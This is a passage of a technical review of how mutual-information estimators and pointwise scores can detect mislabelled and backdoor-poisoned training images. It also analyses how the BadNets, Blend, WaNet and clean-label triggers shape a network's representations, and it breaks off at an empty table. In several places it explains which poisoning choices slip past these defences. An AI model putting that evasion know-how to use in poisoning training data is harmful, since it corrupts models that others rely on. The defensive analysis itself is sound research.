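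McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a more general limit. It applies to any method that computes a lower bound from N samples, with N at least 50, and is right at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. At least 96% of the time, the method's bound will be no higher than 2 ln N + 5, however large the true mutual information is, because a sample from a very rich distribution can look just like a sample from a simpler one with far less information. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in *MINE*'s proof that a moderate number of samples is enough.

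For 50,000 samples, the limit is 26.6 nats. The mutual information between images and ten labels is at most 2.3 nats, so the limit doesn't prevent a defender from measuring it. The limit matters for pairs of high-dimensional variables, such as images and their features, which can share much more information.

InfoNCE, introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), turns the estimate into a multiple-choice problem. For each input x, it takes the true label y₁ and K − 1 labels from random examples, and trains the critic to give the true one the highest score. The estimate is the average of

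log [ e^f(x,y₁) / ((1/K) Σ e^f(x,y_k)) ]

The sum includes the true label's own term, so the ratio can't exceed K and the estimate can't exceed log K. Abdelaleem and colleagues saw this ceiling with batches of 128, where the estimate levelled off near log 128 (4.85 nats) while the true value kept rising. But InfoNCE has much lower variance than competing estimators, as *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) points out.

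*Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) explains that the best InfoNCE critic is the PMI plus an arbitrary function of x. A defender who scores single examples therefore can't directly compare the scores of two different images. If the set of labels is small, the defender can easily correct this by subtracting log Σ p(y)e^f(x,y), summed over all labels, from each image's scores.

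Both methods can also overfit. A critic that memorises the pairs in its training data gives an inflated estimate. Many published tests avoid this by drawing fresh data at every training step, but a defender has one fixed dataset. Abdelaleem and colleagues propose stopping the training early, repeating the estimate on subsets of the data to detect bias, and reporting a confidence interval. With these checks, they got reliable estimates for artificial data with 500 coordinates and as few as 256 samples, provided that the dependence ran through a few hidden variables. The link between a trigger and a label meets this condition because it runs through a single yes-or-no variable. However, their result doesn't show that a critic will find a trigger that is present in only 1% of the data.

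### Usable information from a classifier

An ordinary classifier also provides an estimate, in the form of the usable information mentioned earlier. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the formal definition for a family V of models. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average loss, −log f(y|x), that a model in the family can reach when it receives the input, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest it can reach with a blank input. The usable information is

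I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

To compute the usable information, one trains one classifier on the inputs and another on blanks, then subtracts the first classifier's average loss on held-out examples from the second's. With ten equally common classes, the blank-input classifier has a loss of 2.30 nats. If the image classifier has a loss of 0.30, the usable information is 2.00 nats. The same subtraction for one example gives a pointwise score, log f(y|x) − log f(y|blank), which is the PMI with the models' probabilities in place of the true ones. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, this score can be negative, which happens when the image classifier gives the example's label a lower probability than the blank-input classifier does.

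If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. A real classifier's expected loss can't be lower than H(Y|X), so subtracting that loss from the true H(Y) gives at most I(X;Y), apart from sampling error. However, usable information doesn't always obey the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that processing an input can increase its usable information, because a model may learn more easily from good features than from raw data.

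The estimate depends on the architecture and on how well the training went. It must be computed on held-out examples, because a network that has memorised random labels has a loss near zero on its training data, which would give an estimate near H(Y), the same error as counting. Holding out part of a poisoned dataset doesn't remove the backdoor, since the held-out part also contains triggered images and the classifier will predict their labels correctly.

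### Information in a deterministic network

Some studies of backdoors measure I(X;T), the mutual information between the input X and a hidden layer's representation T. In an ordinary network, this quantity doesn't help detect backdoors. The network computes T from X without randomness, so H(T|X) = 0 and I(X;T) = H(T). If each of the n training images has a different representation, T takes n equally likely values and I(X;T) = log n. For 50,000 images this is 10.8 nats, whether the network is untrained, clean or backdoored.

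Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) show in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that a network with a strictly increasing activation function, such as tanh, gives distinct inputs distinct representations for almost all weights. ReLU outputs zero for all negative inputs and could merge some images, although two different photographs will rarely produce exactly the same values across a wide layer. If X is continuous instead of a finite set of images, I(X;T) is infinite. An image's identity can be encoded in the tenth decimal place of a neuron's output, where it has no practical effect on the prediction. Liu and colleagues note that I(T;Y) is likewise constant.

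Earlier studies nevertheless plotted values of I(X;T) that rose and fell during training, because they binned the neurons' outputs. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated such an experiment with 4,096 inputs. With small bins the curves settled at log 4,096, or 8.3 nats, and with larger bins their shape depended on the bin size. Binning treats inputs as identical when their outputs fall in the same bins, so the binned value measures how tightly the representations cluster, which can be useful to know but isn't mutual information.

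One remedy is to add random Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron. The same image then produces a slightly different T each time, and images with nearby representations become hard to tell apart. I(X;T) is then roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable clusters, so it changes as the network learns. The noise has to be present during training. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that if researchers add noise only when they take the measurement, they measure a different system from the one they trained.

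Noise reduces accuracy. Goldfeld and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, which averaged 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with a noise level of 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. Low noise preserves accuracy but requires more samples for the estimate. In one of their experiments, guaranteeing an error of about 0.8 nats would have required four billion samples, although they found the results stable at four million. The noise level also affects I(X;T), so estimates from networks with different noise levels aren't directly comparable.

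Liu and colleagues used this approach for backdoored networks, with a noise level of 0.4. They had to modify ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to keep its test accuracy above 90%. A defender who wants to measure I(X;T) would also have to train a noisy network, and couldn't apply the method to an ordinary model that someone else trained.

### Testing the estimator on a backdoored dataset

Before measuring anything in these networks, Liu and colleagues checked their estimator against known values, beginning with Gaussian variables, for which mutual information has an exact formula. Y had five independent coordinates, each with variance 3, and X consisted of the first three plus noise with variance 0.5. Their true mutual information is 3 × ½ log 7, or 2.92 nats. Liu and colleagues trained MINE and InfoNCE critics with the same architecture for 300 epochs. InfoNCE reached the true value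 faster, fluctuated less and ended closer to it, so they chose it for the rest of their work. With 256 random comparisons per true pair, InfoNCE can't give estimates above about 5.5 nats, so this test didn't cover the higher values at which it fails.

The next experiment used CIFAR-10 with a Blend attack, which faintly mixes a trigger pattern into the whole image. The attack poisoned 10% of the images in each class.

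| Quantity | Estimate, nats | Reference value, nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I(X;B), image and trigger | 0.3208 | at most 0.3251 |
| I(B;Y), trigger and label | 0.1929 | exactly 0.1936 |
| I(B;Y_pred), trigger and the model's predicted probabilities | 0.3025 | at most 0.3251 |

The reference values follow from the poisoning rate and the class sizes, as derived earlier. The estimate of I(X;B) is the most impressive, since the critic had to detect a faint pattern in real photographs. I(B;Y) is easier to estimate because B has two values and Y has ten, so a table of twenty counts would be enough without a neural network.

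Liu and colleagues also checked their estimates against two inequalities. Fano's inequality requires at least 1.33 nats for a model with 80% accuracy on this dataset, and they estimated the mutual information between images and predictions at about 1.9 nats. That estimate stayed below their estimate of I(X;T) throughout training, as the data processing inequality requires. These checks can expose a badly wrong estimate but can miss errors of half a nat.

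The main limitation for detection is that the experimenters knew B. They planted the triggers themselves and trained the critic on images marked as triggered or not. A defender doesn't have these marks, and one who did could delete the triggered images. The results show that InfoNCE can accurately measure a backdoor's dependence once someone has identified the trigger, but not that it can find a trigger.

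### Estimation error and the size of the signal

At a 1% poisoning rate, I(B;Y) is only 0.023 nats. If the defender knew B, they could still measure this easily from a table of counts, because the sampling error with 50,000 images would be about 0.001 nats. But the defender doesn't know B and has to estimate mutual information from images or features, where errors are larger.

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues measured such errors in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026). They paired images that shared information only through their classes, so they could set the true mutual information in advance. They tested raw MNIST images and 16- or 512-coordinate CIFAR-10 features from a trained network. Besides KSG, MINE and InfoNCE, they tried MINDE, which estimates mutual information with diffusion models of the kind used to generate images. The table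 gives the errors for true values from 0.5 to 2.3 nats.

| Data | Estimator | Error, nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw MNIST images | MINE | 0.24–0.40 |
| Raw MNIST images | MINDE | 0.18–0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 features, 16 coordinates | KSG | 0.00–0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 features, 16 coordinates | MINE | 0.01–0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 features, 16 coordinates | InfoNCE | 0.01–0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 features, 16 coordinates | MINDE | 0.12–0.23 |
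| CIFAR-10 features, 512 coordinates | MINE | 0.02–0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 features, 512 coordinates | InfoNCE | 0.02–0.03 |

On raw images, MINE's error is at least ten times the backdoor's signal of 0.023 nats. On compressed features, the errors of MINE and InfoNCE are about as large as the signal, and MINDE's are five to ten times the signal. KSG does better with 16 coordinates, but it was too slow to run on the raw images or the larger features. Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best in every setting and that compressing the data first helps even neural estimators. Another comparison, *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025), found that a modified InfoNCE was the most accurate on Gaussian data, MNIST images and text features. The true values in that comparison ranged from 2 to 10 bits (1.4 to 6.9 nats), so it doesn't test a signal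 as small as a backdoor's either.

Compression may also remove the trigger that a defender needs to detect. The CIFAR-10 features come from clean images. A network trained on poisoned data would produce different features, which Foresti and colleagues didn't test.

Rare triggers also make estimation harder. At the 1% rate, the triggered images contribute about 98% of I(B;Y), so a critic that fails to learn them misses almost all of it. Foresti and colleagues saw a related effect in an artificial test where rare and common events had very different PMI values. The estimators tended not to learn the highly variable parts of the distribution, which biased their results.

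A defender could instead estimate the total, I(X;Y), and look for a change. For the ten-class backdoor at a 1% rate, that change is 0.0004 nats. KSG's largest error on the compressed features was 0.01 nats, 25 times as large. The defender would also need to know the total from before the attack.

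## Scoring single training examples by pointwise mutual information

A backdoor at a 1% poisoning rate changes I(X;Y) by less than the typical estimator's error, but a single poisoned example can have a very unusual score. In the ideal calculation with a fifth of the labels flipped, the scores of correct and flipped labels differed by 3.58 nats. Scoring examples one at a time therefore gives a defender a much larger signal, although each score depends on only a few neighbouring examples. Yang and Weng used this idea to filter out wrong labels.

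### From an image to a score

Their method has four steps:

1. Compress the images with a variational autoencoder.
2. Find each example's nearest neighbours among the compressed images, and compute its local contribution, which is one of the terms that the KSG estimator averages.
3. Rank the examples by this score, either across the whole dataset or within each class.
4. Drop the lowest-ranked examples and train a classifier on the rest.

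The scoring method comes from *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, in which Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) ranked recordings of people operating robots, using the robot's state and the operator's action as the two variables. They compressed the data with variational autoencoders, because the training pushes the compressed data towards a Gaussian distribution, which makes distances meaningful and suits the KSG estimator. MINE and InfoNCE gave less stable rankings on their small datasets, especially with images.

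However, Hejna and colleagues averaged the scores over each recording because single scores are noisier and some necessary steps, such as the gripper closing on an object, are hard to predict and tend to score low. An image dataset has no recordings to average over, so Yang and Weng filter on single scores. An oddly written but correctly labelled digit will tend to score low, like the gripper step.

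The formula in Yang and Weng's paper is the one for two continuous variables. It needs a distance between labels, which they don't specify. If a program treated the labels as the numbers 0 to 9, a 3 would count as closer to a 4 than to a 9, which has nothing to do with the shapes of the digits. Ross's discrete-label form from the previous section needs no such distance:

score = ψ(N) − ψ(N_y) + ψ(k) − ψ(m)

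Here N is the number of examples, and N_y is the number with the scored example's label, including the scored example itself. As before, m is the number of other examples at least as close to the scored example as its k-th nearest neighbor with the same label.

MNIST has 60,000 training images, so N is 60,000 and N_y is about 6,000. With k = 3, if a clear 7 is labelled 7 and its three nearest neighbours are too, then m is also 3. The last two terms cancel, and the score is 11.00 − 8.70 = 2.30. If another 7 is labelled 3, its nearest neighbours are nearly all 7s labelled 7, and the third-nearest image labelled 3 might be the 300th nearest overall. Then m is 300, and the score is 2.30 + 0.92 − 5.70 = −2.48.

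The score approximates PMI because k/m, the share of the neighbourhood with the example's label, estimates p(y|x), and N_y/N estimates p(y). For the mislabelled 7, these estimates are 1% and 10%, so the logarithm of their ratio is −2.30. The score is slightly lower because it uses ψ(3), which is 0.92, instead of log 3, which is 1.10. This correction allows for the randomness of m, and the scores of many such examples average out to their PMI.

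The continuous formula can give nearly the same result if the label codes are so far apart that an example's nearest neighbours always share its label. In that case, if the count in image space includes the k-th neighbour, the formula has ψ(m + 1) instead of ψ(m), which lowers the score by 1/m. The reduction is 0.33 nats for the correct 7 and 0.003 nats for the mislabelled one, and the ranking within a class doesn't change.

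*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), which uses both formulas to choose test questions for language models, gives 3 to 9 as the usual range for k. Increasing k reduces variance but adds bias. That range is for estimating the overall mutual information, where averaging over all examples removes most of the variance. A defender who acts on single scores doesn't get that averaging and may want a larger k. The defender also needs code that returns the single scores. Debian's copy of *_mutual_info.py*, from the Python library scikit-learn, computes Ross's formula but returns only the average, or zero if the average is negative.

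### Results on MNIST

Yang and Weng ran their main tests on MNIST with 20%, 50% or 80% of the labels flipped, and trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the filtered data. The average scores at 20% and 50% were close to the ideal values. This suggests that the compressed digits form clusters that nearly match their classes, although an average can be accurate even when many individual scores are not.

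The paper reports that individual mislabelled images consistently had negative scores. The plot it cites for this shows a dataset with only 5% of the labels flipped, which is a much easier case than its three main settings. It gives no true or false positive rates and doesn't state k or the number of coordinates in the compressed images.

We can calculate the error rates of Ross's form under favourable conditions. Suppose that the classes are equally common, k is 3, and all of an image's relevant neighbours show the same digit as the image. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, each neighbour has an 80% chance of sharing the label of a correctly labelled 7, but only a 2.2% chance of sharing the label of a 7 mislabelled as a 3. The score is negative when m is 26 or more, which happens if fewer than three of the 25 nearest neighbours share the example's label. The last two columns of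 the table show the results for a threshold at zero, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Labels flipped | Average score, Yang and Weng | Ideal I(X;Y) | Flipped labels missed (derived) | Correct labels flagged (derived) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.36 | 2% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 16% | 0% |
| 80% | not stated | 0.04 | 39% | 10% |

Even with perfectly separated classes, the scores become unreliable at high flip rates. At 80%, a random flipped example outscores a random correct one about 15% of the time. With k = 30, this would happen well under 1% of the time, but on real data a larger neighbourhood would include more images of other digits.

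According to the abstract, training on high-scoring examples improved test accuracy by up to 15% compared with random sampling. Yang and Weng don't say which flip rate produced this gain, how much data they kept, or whether they mean percentage points. When few labels were wrong, a classifier trained on the full dataset was already accurate, and filtering only reached similar accuracy with less data. Training on the lowest-scoring examples reduced accuracy sharply, as expected if many of them were mislabeled.

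Random sampling is a weak baseline. A random sample has about the same share of wrong labels as the full dataset, so any score that finds wrong labels better than chance should beat it, at least when there are many wrong labels. A more informative baseline would be the method in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021), which also looks for wrong labels by comparing each example with its neighbours, but doesn't estimate mutual information. Yang and Weng say they plan to add stronger baselines and harder datasets, such as CIFAR-10, but the version they posted in August 2025 with the note "Under Working" was still the only one in February 2026. There seems to be no independent replication.

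They also altered randomly chosen images without changing the labels. Warping digits beyond recognition produced low scores, while heavy Gaussian noise, small rotations and mild scaling left the scores stable. This stability helps a defender who wants to keep ordinary variation in the training data. However, a low score can also come from a damaged image with a correct label.

### Ranking across the dataset or within a class

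Yang and Weng found that ranking within each class gave more stable accuracy than ranking across the whole dataset, and they attribute this to class balance. The formula suggests one way a global ranking upsets that balance. MNIST has 6,742 images of 1s and 5,421 of 5s. A 1 whose nearest neighbours all share its label scores 2.19, while a 5 whose neighbours all share its label scores 2.40. If the defender keeps only a small part of the dataset, a global ranking will drop those 1s before those 5s. Within a class, N_y is the same for every example, so the ranking depends only on m.

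Class-wise ranking works less well if the wrong labels are concentrated in one class. In the dirty-label backdoor at the 10% rate, 9% of the dataset is mislabelled, and all of those images are in class 0, which makes up 19% of the dataset. If the defender drops the lowest-scoring 9% of every class, the images dropped from class 0 make up only 1.7% of the dataset. Even with perfect scores, that is about a fifth of the mislabelled images. The other images dropped, 7.3% of the dataset, are correctly labelled. With the same scores, dropping the lowest 9% in a global ranking would remove all the mislabelled images.

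### The same score from a classifier

A defender can also get p(y|x) from a classifier instead of from neighbours. The result is the pointwise form of usable information from the previous section, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call pointwise V-information (PVI):

PVI(x→y) = log f(y|x) − log g(y|blank)

Here f is the classifier trained on the inputs, and g is the one trained on blanks. The cross-entropy loss of the first classifier on the example is −log f(y|x). With K equally common classes, g gives every label a probability of 1/K, so

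PVI(x→y) = log K − loss

Because log K is the same for every example, ranking from lowest to highest PVI flags the same examples in the same order as ranking from highest to lowest loss. PVI only moves the zero point. With ten classes, PVI is negative when the loss is above 2.30, which means the classifier gives the label a probability below one in ten.

When classes differ in size, PVI and loss still rank examples the same way within a class but can disagree across classes. Suppose two examples each have a loss of 1.0, one in a class with half the data and the other in a class with 1%. Their PVIs are −0.31 and +3.61, because PVI, unlike loss alone, compares how likely a label is given the input with how likely it is in general. The first example's label is less likely given the input, and the second's is far more likely.

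Ethayarajh and colleagues judged some of the ten lowest-scoring test sentences in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, to be mislabelled. One was "Cynthia chewed", which was labelled "ungrammatical" and had a PVI of −2.43 nats. But the scores depend partly on the model. On CoLA, scores from different language models had a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.65, compared with more than 0.80 on an easier dataset. On a hard dataset, the defender's choice of classifier could therefore affect which examples get flagged.

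On balanced data, loss and PVI give the same ranking, so tests of loss as a detector of wrong labels also apply to PVI. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) ranked examples by their loss under language models that had not trained on those examples. On real errors in film reviews, product reviews and legal documents, this raised the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a ranking puts true errors first, by 9 to 36 percentage points over existing models. In an experiment on tweets, there was little or no improvement from adding Confident Learning, a more elaborate method that adjusts the classifier's probabilities to account for mislabelling.

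Chong and colleagues also found that some kinds of label error are easier to detect than others. They gave 5% of the words in a set of tweets wrong part-of-speech labels, using either random flips or mistakes that human annotators had made. The random flips had clearly higher losses than the clean data, while the human mistakes overlapped with it much more. People tend to make mistakes on ambiguous examples, and a model can learn the pattern in those mistakes. Yang and Weng's random flips are therefore probably an easy test, and an attacker can choose wrong labels that are harder to detect.

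For example, suppose an attacker relabels a fifth of all the 2s as 3s. This raises the number of images labelled 3 from about 6,000 to about 7,200. For a flipped 2, the third-nearest image labelled 3 is typically around the fifteenth-nearest image overall, so the flipped 2 scores about +0.37. A threshold at zero misses it, although a correctly labelled 2 usually scores higher.

The defender also has to allow for false alarms. When Chong and colleagues had crowd workers recheck 1,310 film reviews that Confident Learning had flagged, the workers judged 769 of the original labels to be correct.

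### Held-out scores

Like the total usable information, PVI must be computed on held-out examples. If a network has memorised the label 3 for a picture of a 7, that mislabelled example gets a PVI near +2.30, the same as a correctly labelled one.

The usual solution is cross-validation. The defender splits the data randomly into, say, five parts, called folds, trains a classifier on four of them and scores the examples in the fifth. Repeating this for each fold gives every example a score from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. This works for random flips because the flips in four folds give no information about which labels in the fifth are wrong. With 20% of the labels flipped, an ideal classifier trained on the other folds assigns the label 3 a probability of only 2.2% for a 7, so a 7 labeled 3 gets a PVI of −1.50.

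Held-out scoring doesn't completely prevent overfitting. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained language models for ten epochs (passes through the data) and found that usable information on held-out examples declined after the first few, though accuracy barely fell. The models had become less certain of the correct labels but still predicted most of them. A defender would do better to stop training when the held-out loss is lowest.

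Nearest-neighbour scores have a similar safeguard, because an example doesn't count as its own neighbour. But if the features come from a classifier trained on the same examples, the network may have learned to place the flipped 7 among the 3s, where its wrong label looks normal. To avoid this, the defender must also train the feature network on other folds. An ordinary variational autoencoder doesn't have this problem, because it is trained without labels.

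Backdoored examples should escape detection by cross-validation, because their wrong labels follow a rule that a classifier can learn. Suppose 500 of 50,000 training images carry a trigger and the target label. With five random folds, each classifier trains on about 400 triggered images and scores the other 100 or so. If 400 are enough to teach it the backdoor, it will predict the target label for the held-out triggered images and give them a low loss. This is an inference from how backdoors work, and there seems to be no direct test of it.

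Two exceptions seem plausible. An attack that barely works with the full number of poisoned examples might fail when a classifier trains on only half of them, so two folds could expose it. A defender could also divide the data by supplier instead of at random. If all the triggered images came from one supplier, the classifier that scores them would have trained without any of them, so it would act as a clean reference.

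### Where a triggered image sits

A nearest-neighbour score depends on which images are close together in the feature space, which can change with how the network is trained. The plots in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) compare two ways of training a network on the same poisoned images, for a dirty-label patch attack and for the label-consistent attack. The poisoned images formed their own cluster when the network was trained with labels, but were close to images of their true class when it was trained by self-supervised learning, which uses only the images.

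The effect on the score is again an inference. Suppose an attacker stamps a patch on 1% of each class in a balanced dataset of 50,000 images and labels them all 0, so that class 0 grows to 5,450. If one of these images shows a horse, its neighbours in a feature space that ignores the patch are other horses, about 1% of which have the label 0. With k = 3, m is around 300 and the score is about −2.56, much like that of a flipped label. *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) also argues, without using mutual information, that a poisoned image may stand out in features learned without labels because its label disagrees with those of its neighbours.

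In the poisoned network's own features, the horse's neighbours are other triggered images, all labelled 0. This makes m 3 and the score +2.22, the same as for a clean class-0 image whose neighbours all share its label. Since m can't be smaller than k, this is also the highest score any class-0 image can get. Looking for unusually high scores therefore doesn't help find triggered images, although looking for unusually low classifier loss can, since triggered images may have lower loss than clean ones.

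It isn't clear which of these cases applies to a variational autoencoder, since Yang and Weng didn't test any triggers. Their scores stayed stable under heavy Gaussian noise, which suggests that their compressed images leave out much of the fine detail, so a small patch might be lost too. But a patch that looks the same in hundreds of images is easier to encode than random noise, and a pattern blended into the whole image is probably harder to leave out.

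Features learned without labels can still depend on the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes an attack that pastes a patch only on images from one category. A network trained to give similar features to different versions of the same image then learns to associate the patch with that category.

A defender could compute the score in both spaces and compare the results. A dirty-label triggered image should score low in features that ignore the trigger and high in the poisoned network's features. An ordinary mislabelled image should score low in both, provided the network didn't train on it. The comparison might help distinguish an attack from a labelling mistake, but it is untested. It wouldn't find a clean-label backdoor whose images still look like their class, because a triggered image of a dog labelled "dog" has neighbours with the same label in either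 space.

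## Measuring information in a network as it learns a backdoor

A triggered image's score depends on where the network places it among other images, and that position changes during training. Liu and colleagues used a framework called the information bottleneck to follow these changes, estimating mutual information separately for triggered and clean images at several points in training.

### The information bottleneck

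The information bottleneck treats a representation T as good if it keeps what predicts the label Y and discards everything else about the input X. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) credits the idea to Tishby and colleagues in 2000. Their method looks for the T that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where a larger β gives more weight to prediction. Take 50,000 clean images in ten equal classes. A T that records exactly which image it came from has an I(X;T) of 10.8 nats, and a T that records only the label has 2.30. Both predict the label perfectly, so the second is better.

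If a network reached this ideal, its T would be "class 0" for both a triggered horse and an ordinary class-0 image, so a dirty-label backdoor could not be detected from T. A defender who searches T for a backdoor therefore relies on T containing more than the label.

*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes how Tishby and Zaslavsky applied the idea to deep networks in 2015. They proposed that training has a fitting phase, in which I(T;Y) rises, and then a compression phase, in which I(X;T) falls. Compression was supposed to explain why networks do well on new data.

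Researchers still disagree about compression. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites MNIST experiments that found no compression phase with ReLU, and a later analysis of the image classifier VGG16 on CIFAR-10 that found both phases. Results can also depend on the estimator. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) found no interpretable pattern with kernel density estimation, which smooths data points into a continuous distribution, although binning had given one.

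Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided part of this problem by training 375 small networks whose measured neurons output only 0 or 1. Mutual information is then finite without added noise, and it can be estimated by counting output patterns if the layer is small enough. With 10,000 images, the limit is about ten neurons, because in wider layers nearly every image has its own pattern. In most of their experiments, I(X;T) ended at least 25% below its peak. But the rank correlation between I(X;T) and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to +0.86, depending on the task and the network, so this compression alone doesn't show whether training went well.

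For backdoors, a more useful way to think of I(X;T) in a noisy network is as roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable clusters. Ten equal clusters give about 2.30 nats, and one tight cluster gives nearly zero. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that I(X;T) falls as images of the same class move together. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) similarly relates compression late in training to a shrinking spread within each class.

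### One class at a time

Liu and colleagues trained each network on the whole dataset but estimated mutual information within one class at a time, because an average over all classes could hide a change in the target class. Within a class, every example has the same label, so H(Y) = 0 and I(T;Y) must also be zero. They therefore replaced Y with Y_pred, the network's vector of predicted probabilities, which can differ between images with the same label.

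They interpret a high I(T;Y_pred) as a sign that the network is confident about the class, but the quantity measures how much the predictions vary with T. If a network gives every picture of a dog the same probabilities, with 0.99 for "dog", Y_pred is constant and I(T;Y_pred) is zero, although the network is very confident. If it gives half the pictures 0.99 and the other half 0.60, I(T;Y_pred) can reach log 2, although the network is less confident on average.

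Liu and colleagues divide training into four phases:

- early learning, when I(X;T) rises
- transition, around its peak
- compression, when it begins to fall
- final convergence, when learning settles

No numerical boundaries are given, so a defender watching a network train would know that I(X;T) had peaked only after it had fallen for a while.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 with noise added to its hidden layers, trained for 120 epochs. Liu and colleagues measured three groups of images from class 0, the target class: triggered images, clean images, and a sample of both in their actual proportions. They compared these with clean images from other classes. At the 10% poisoning rate, class 0 contains 5,000 triggered and 4,500 clean images, so triggered images make up 53% of the mixed sample.

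They repeated the main experiments with VGG16 and with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers from which they took 4,000 images per class. They tested six attacks:

- BadNets, which stamps a patch on the image
- Blend, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image
- Adap-Blend, a variant of Blend designed to stop triggered images from forming their own cluster
- WaNet, which bends the image slightly
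- FTrojan, which alters the image's frequencies
- the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, here called LC

The dirty-label attacks poisoned 10% of every class. Four of the six attacks were also run at a lower rate, which was 1% for the dirty-label attacks. LC poisoned 25% or 10% of the target class, which is 2.5% or 1% of the dataset.

### How the attacks differed

The table describes the triggered images at the higher rates, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column comes from t-SNE plots, which draw high-dimensional points in two dimensions and can distort the distances between them.

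| Attack | I(X;T) compared with clean images | I(T;Y_pred) at the end | Position in T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | Rises fast and stays higher | Similar | Separate cluster early, then several subclusters |
| Blend | Lower, near zero at the end | Lower | Small, compact, separate cluster |
| WaNet | Similar early, then a moderate drop that ends above Blend | Lower | Mixed with clean images early, then a loose cluster |
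| LC | Lower at the end | Slightly lower | Scattered early, then merges into the target class |

No single pattern in I(X;T) identifies all of these backdoors. A defender who looked for unusually high values would find BadNets but miss Blend, whose values are unusually low. With LC, class 0 as a whole had a higher I(X;T) than the other classes early in training, but its triggered images ended below the clean ones. The paper is inconsistent about LC, since its discussion of the clusters says that merging into the target class increases the triggered images' I(X;T).

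Liu and colleagues found the same general patterns on SVHN and when they halved the noise level, which raised all the values. The results differed more on VGG16, where triggered BadNets images were harder to distinguish from clean ones by I(X;T), and I(T;Y_pred) stayed higher for Blend and WaNet than on ResNet-18. None of these checks used an estimator other than InfoNCE, so they don't rule out the kind of disagreement between estimators found for other ResNets. InfoNCE also can't return more than about 6.2 nats with the 512 random comparisons used for I(X;T), but identifying one image among 4,500 takes 8.4 nats.

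At the lower poisoning rates, I(X;T) for class 0 as a whole converged to nearly the same value as for the other classes, but the triggered images still had unusual mutual information. For Blend and WaNet, the triggered images' I(X;T) fell quickly to near zero, and for BadNets and LC, their I(T;Y_pred) was much lower than at the higher rates.

The chain rule explains why the class looks normal. If a share s of the class carries the trigger, then within that class

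I(X;T) = s × (value for triggered images) + (1 − s) × (value for clean images) + I(B;T)

The last term is the information T gives about whether the trigger is present, and it can't exceed h(s). In a 1% dirty-label attack, class 0 has 500 triggered images among 5,450, so s is 9.2% and h(s) is 0.31 nats. If the triggered images have a value of zero and T separates them perfectly from the clean ones, the class loses 9.2% of its clean value and gains 0.31 nats. The net change is at most about 0.3 nats for any clean value that InfoNCE can return, and it is zero when the clean value is 3.3 nats.

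Liu and colleagues also report that class 0 looked normal under Blend at the 10% rate, when more than half the class carried the trigger. By the same calculation, the class would match the others only if clean images had a value of about 1.3 nats. If clean images had a value of 3 nats, class 0 would have only 2.1. This attack may therefore be easier to see in networks that keep more information about each image.

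### Does the network encode both the trigger and the content?

Liu and colleagues explain the high values for BadNets by saying that the network has to encode both the original content of each triggered image and the patch. But the patch can't explain the result for the triggered images on their own. They all carry the same patch, so its presence has zero entropy within the group and adds nothing to I(X;T).

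A simpler explanation is that the triggered images come from all ten classes, while each clean group comes from one. Suppose the network places each clean class in a single cluster and the triggered images in ten clusters, one for each original class. I(X;T) is then zero for a clean class and 2.30 nats for the triggered images. In the mixed class 0, the ten original classes contribute 0.53 × 2.30 = 1.21 nats, and the presence or absence of the patch contributes at most 0.69 nats.

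The content part of their explanation has better support. Blend's images also come from all ten classes, yet their I(X;T) ends near zero, so varied inputs alone don't produce a high value. The network also has to keep some of the variation, which fits the subclusters in the BadNets plots. Liu and colleagues suggest that Blend's pattern damages content across the whole image, whereas a patch leaves most of it intact. That is plausible, but a network could also discard intact content once the trigger predicts the label.

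Two experiments could separate these explanations. One would compare the triggered images with an equally large clean group drawn from all ten classes, whereas Liu and colleagues compared them only with single clean classes. The other would measure how much information T carries about a triggered image's original class. If the network keeps that information for BadNets and discards it for Blend, this second measurement should be near 2.30 nats for BadNets and near zero for Blend.

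### The stealth score

Liu and colleagues combine the curves into a stealth score, which is lower when class 0 behaves more like the other classes. At each chosen epoch e, they take a group k of class-0 images (clean, triggered or all) and compute

Δ_X(e,k) = |I(X;T) for group k − average I(X;T) for the other classes|

They compute Δ_P(e,k) in the same way from I(T;Y_pred), after rescaling the mutual information values to a common range. With E epochs and three groups, the score is

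Score = (1/(2 × E × 3)) Σ_e Σ_k [Δ_X(e,k) + Δ_P(e,k)]

| Dataset and poisoning rate | Attack | I(X;T) part | I(T;Y_pred) part | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
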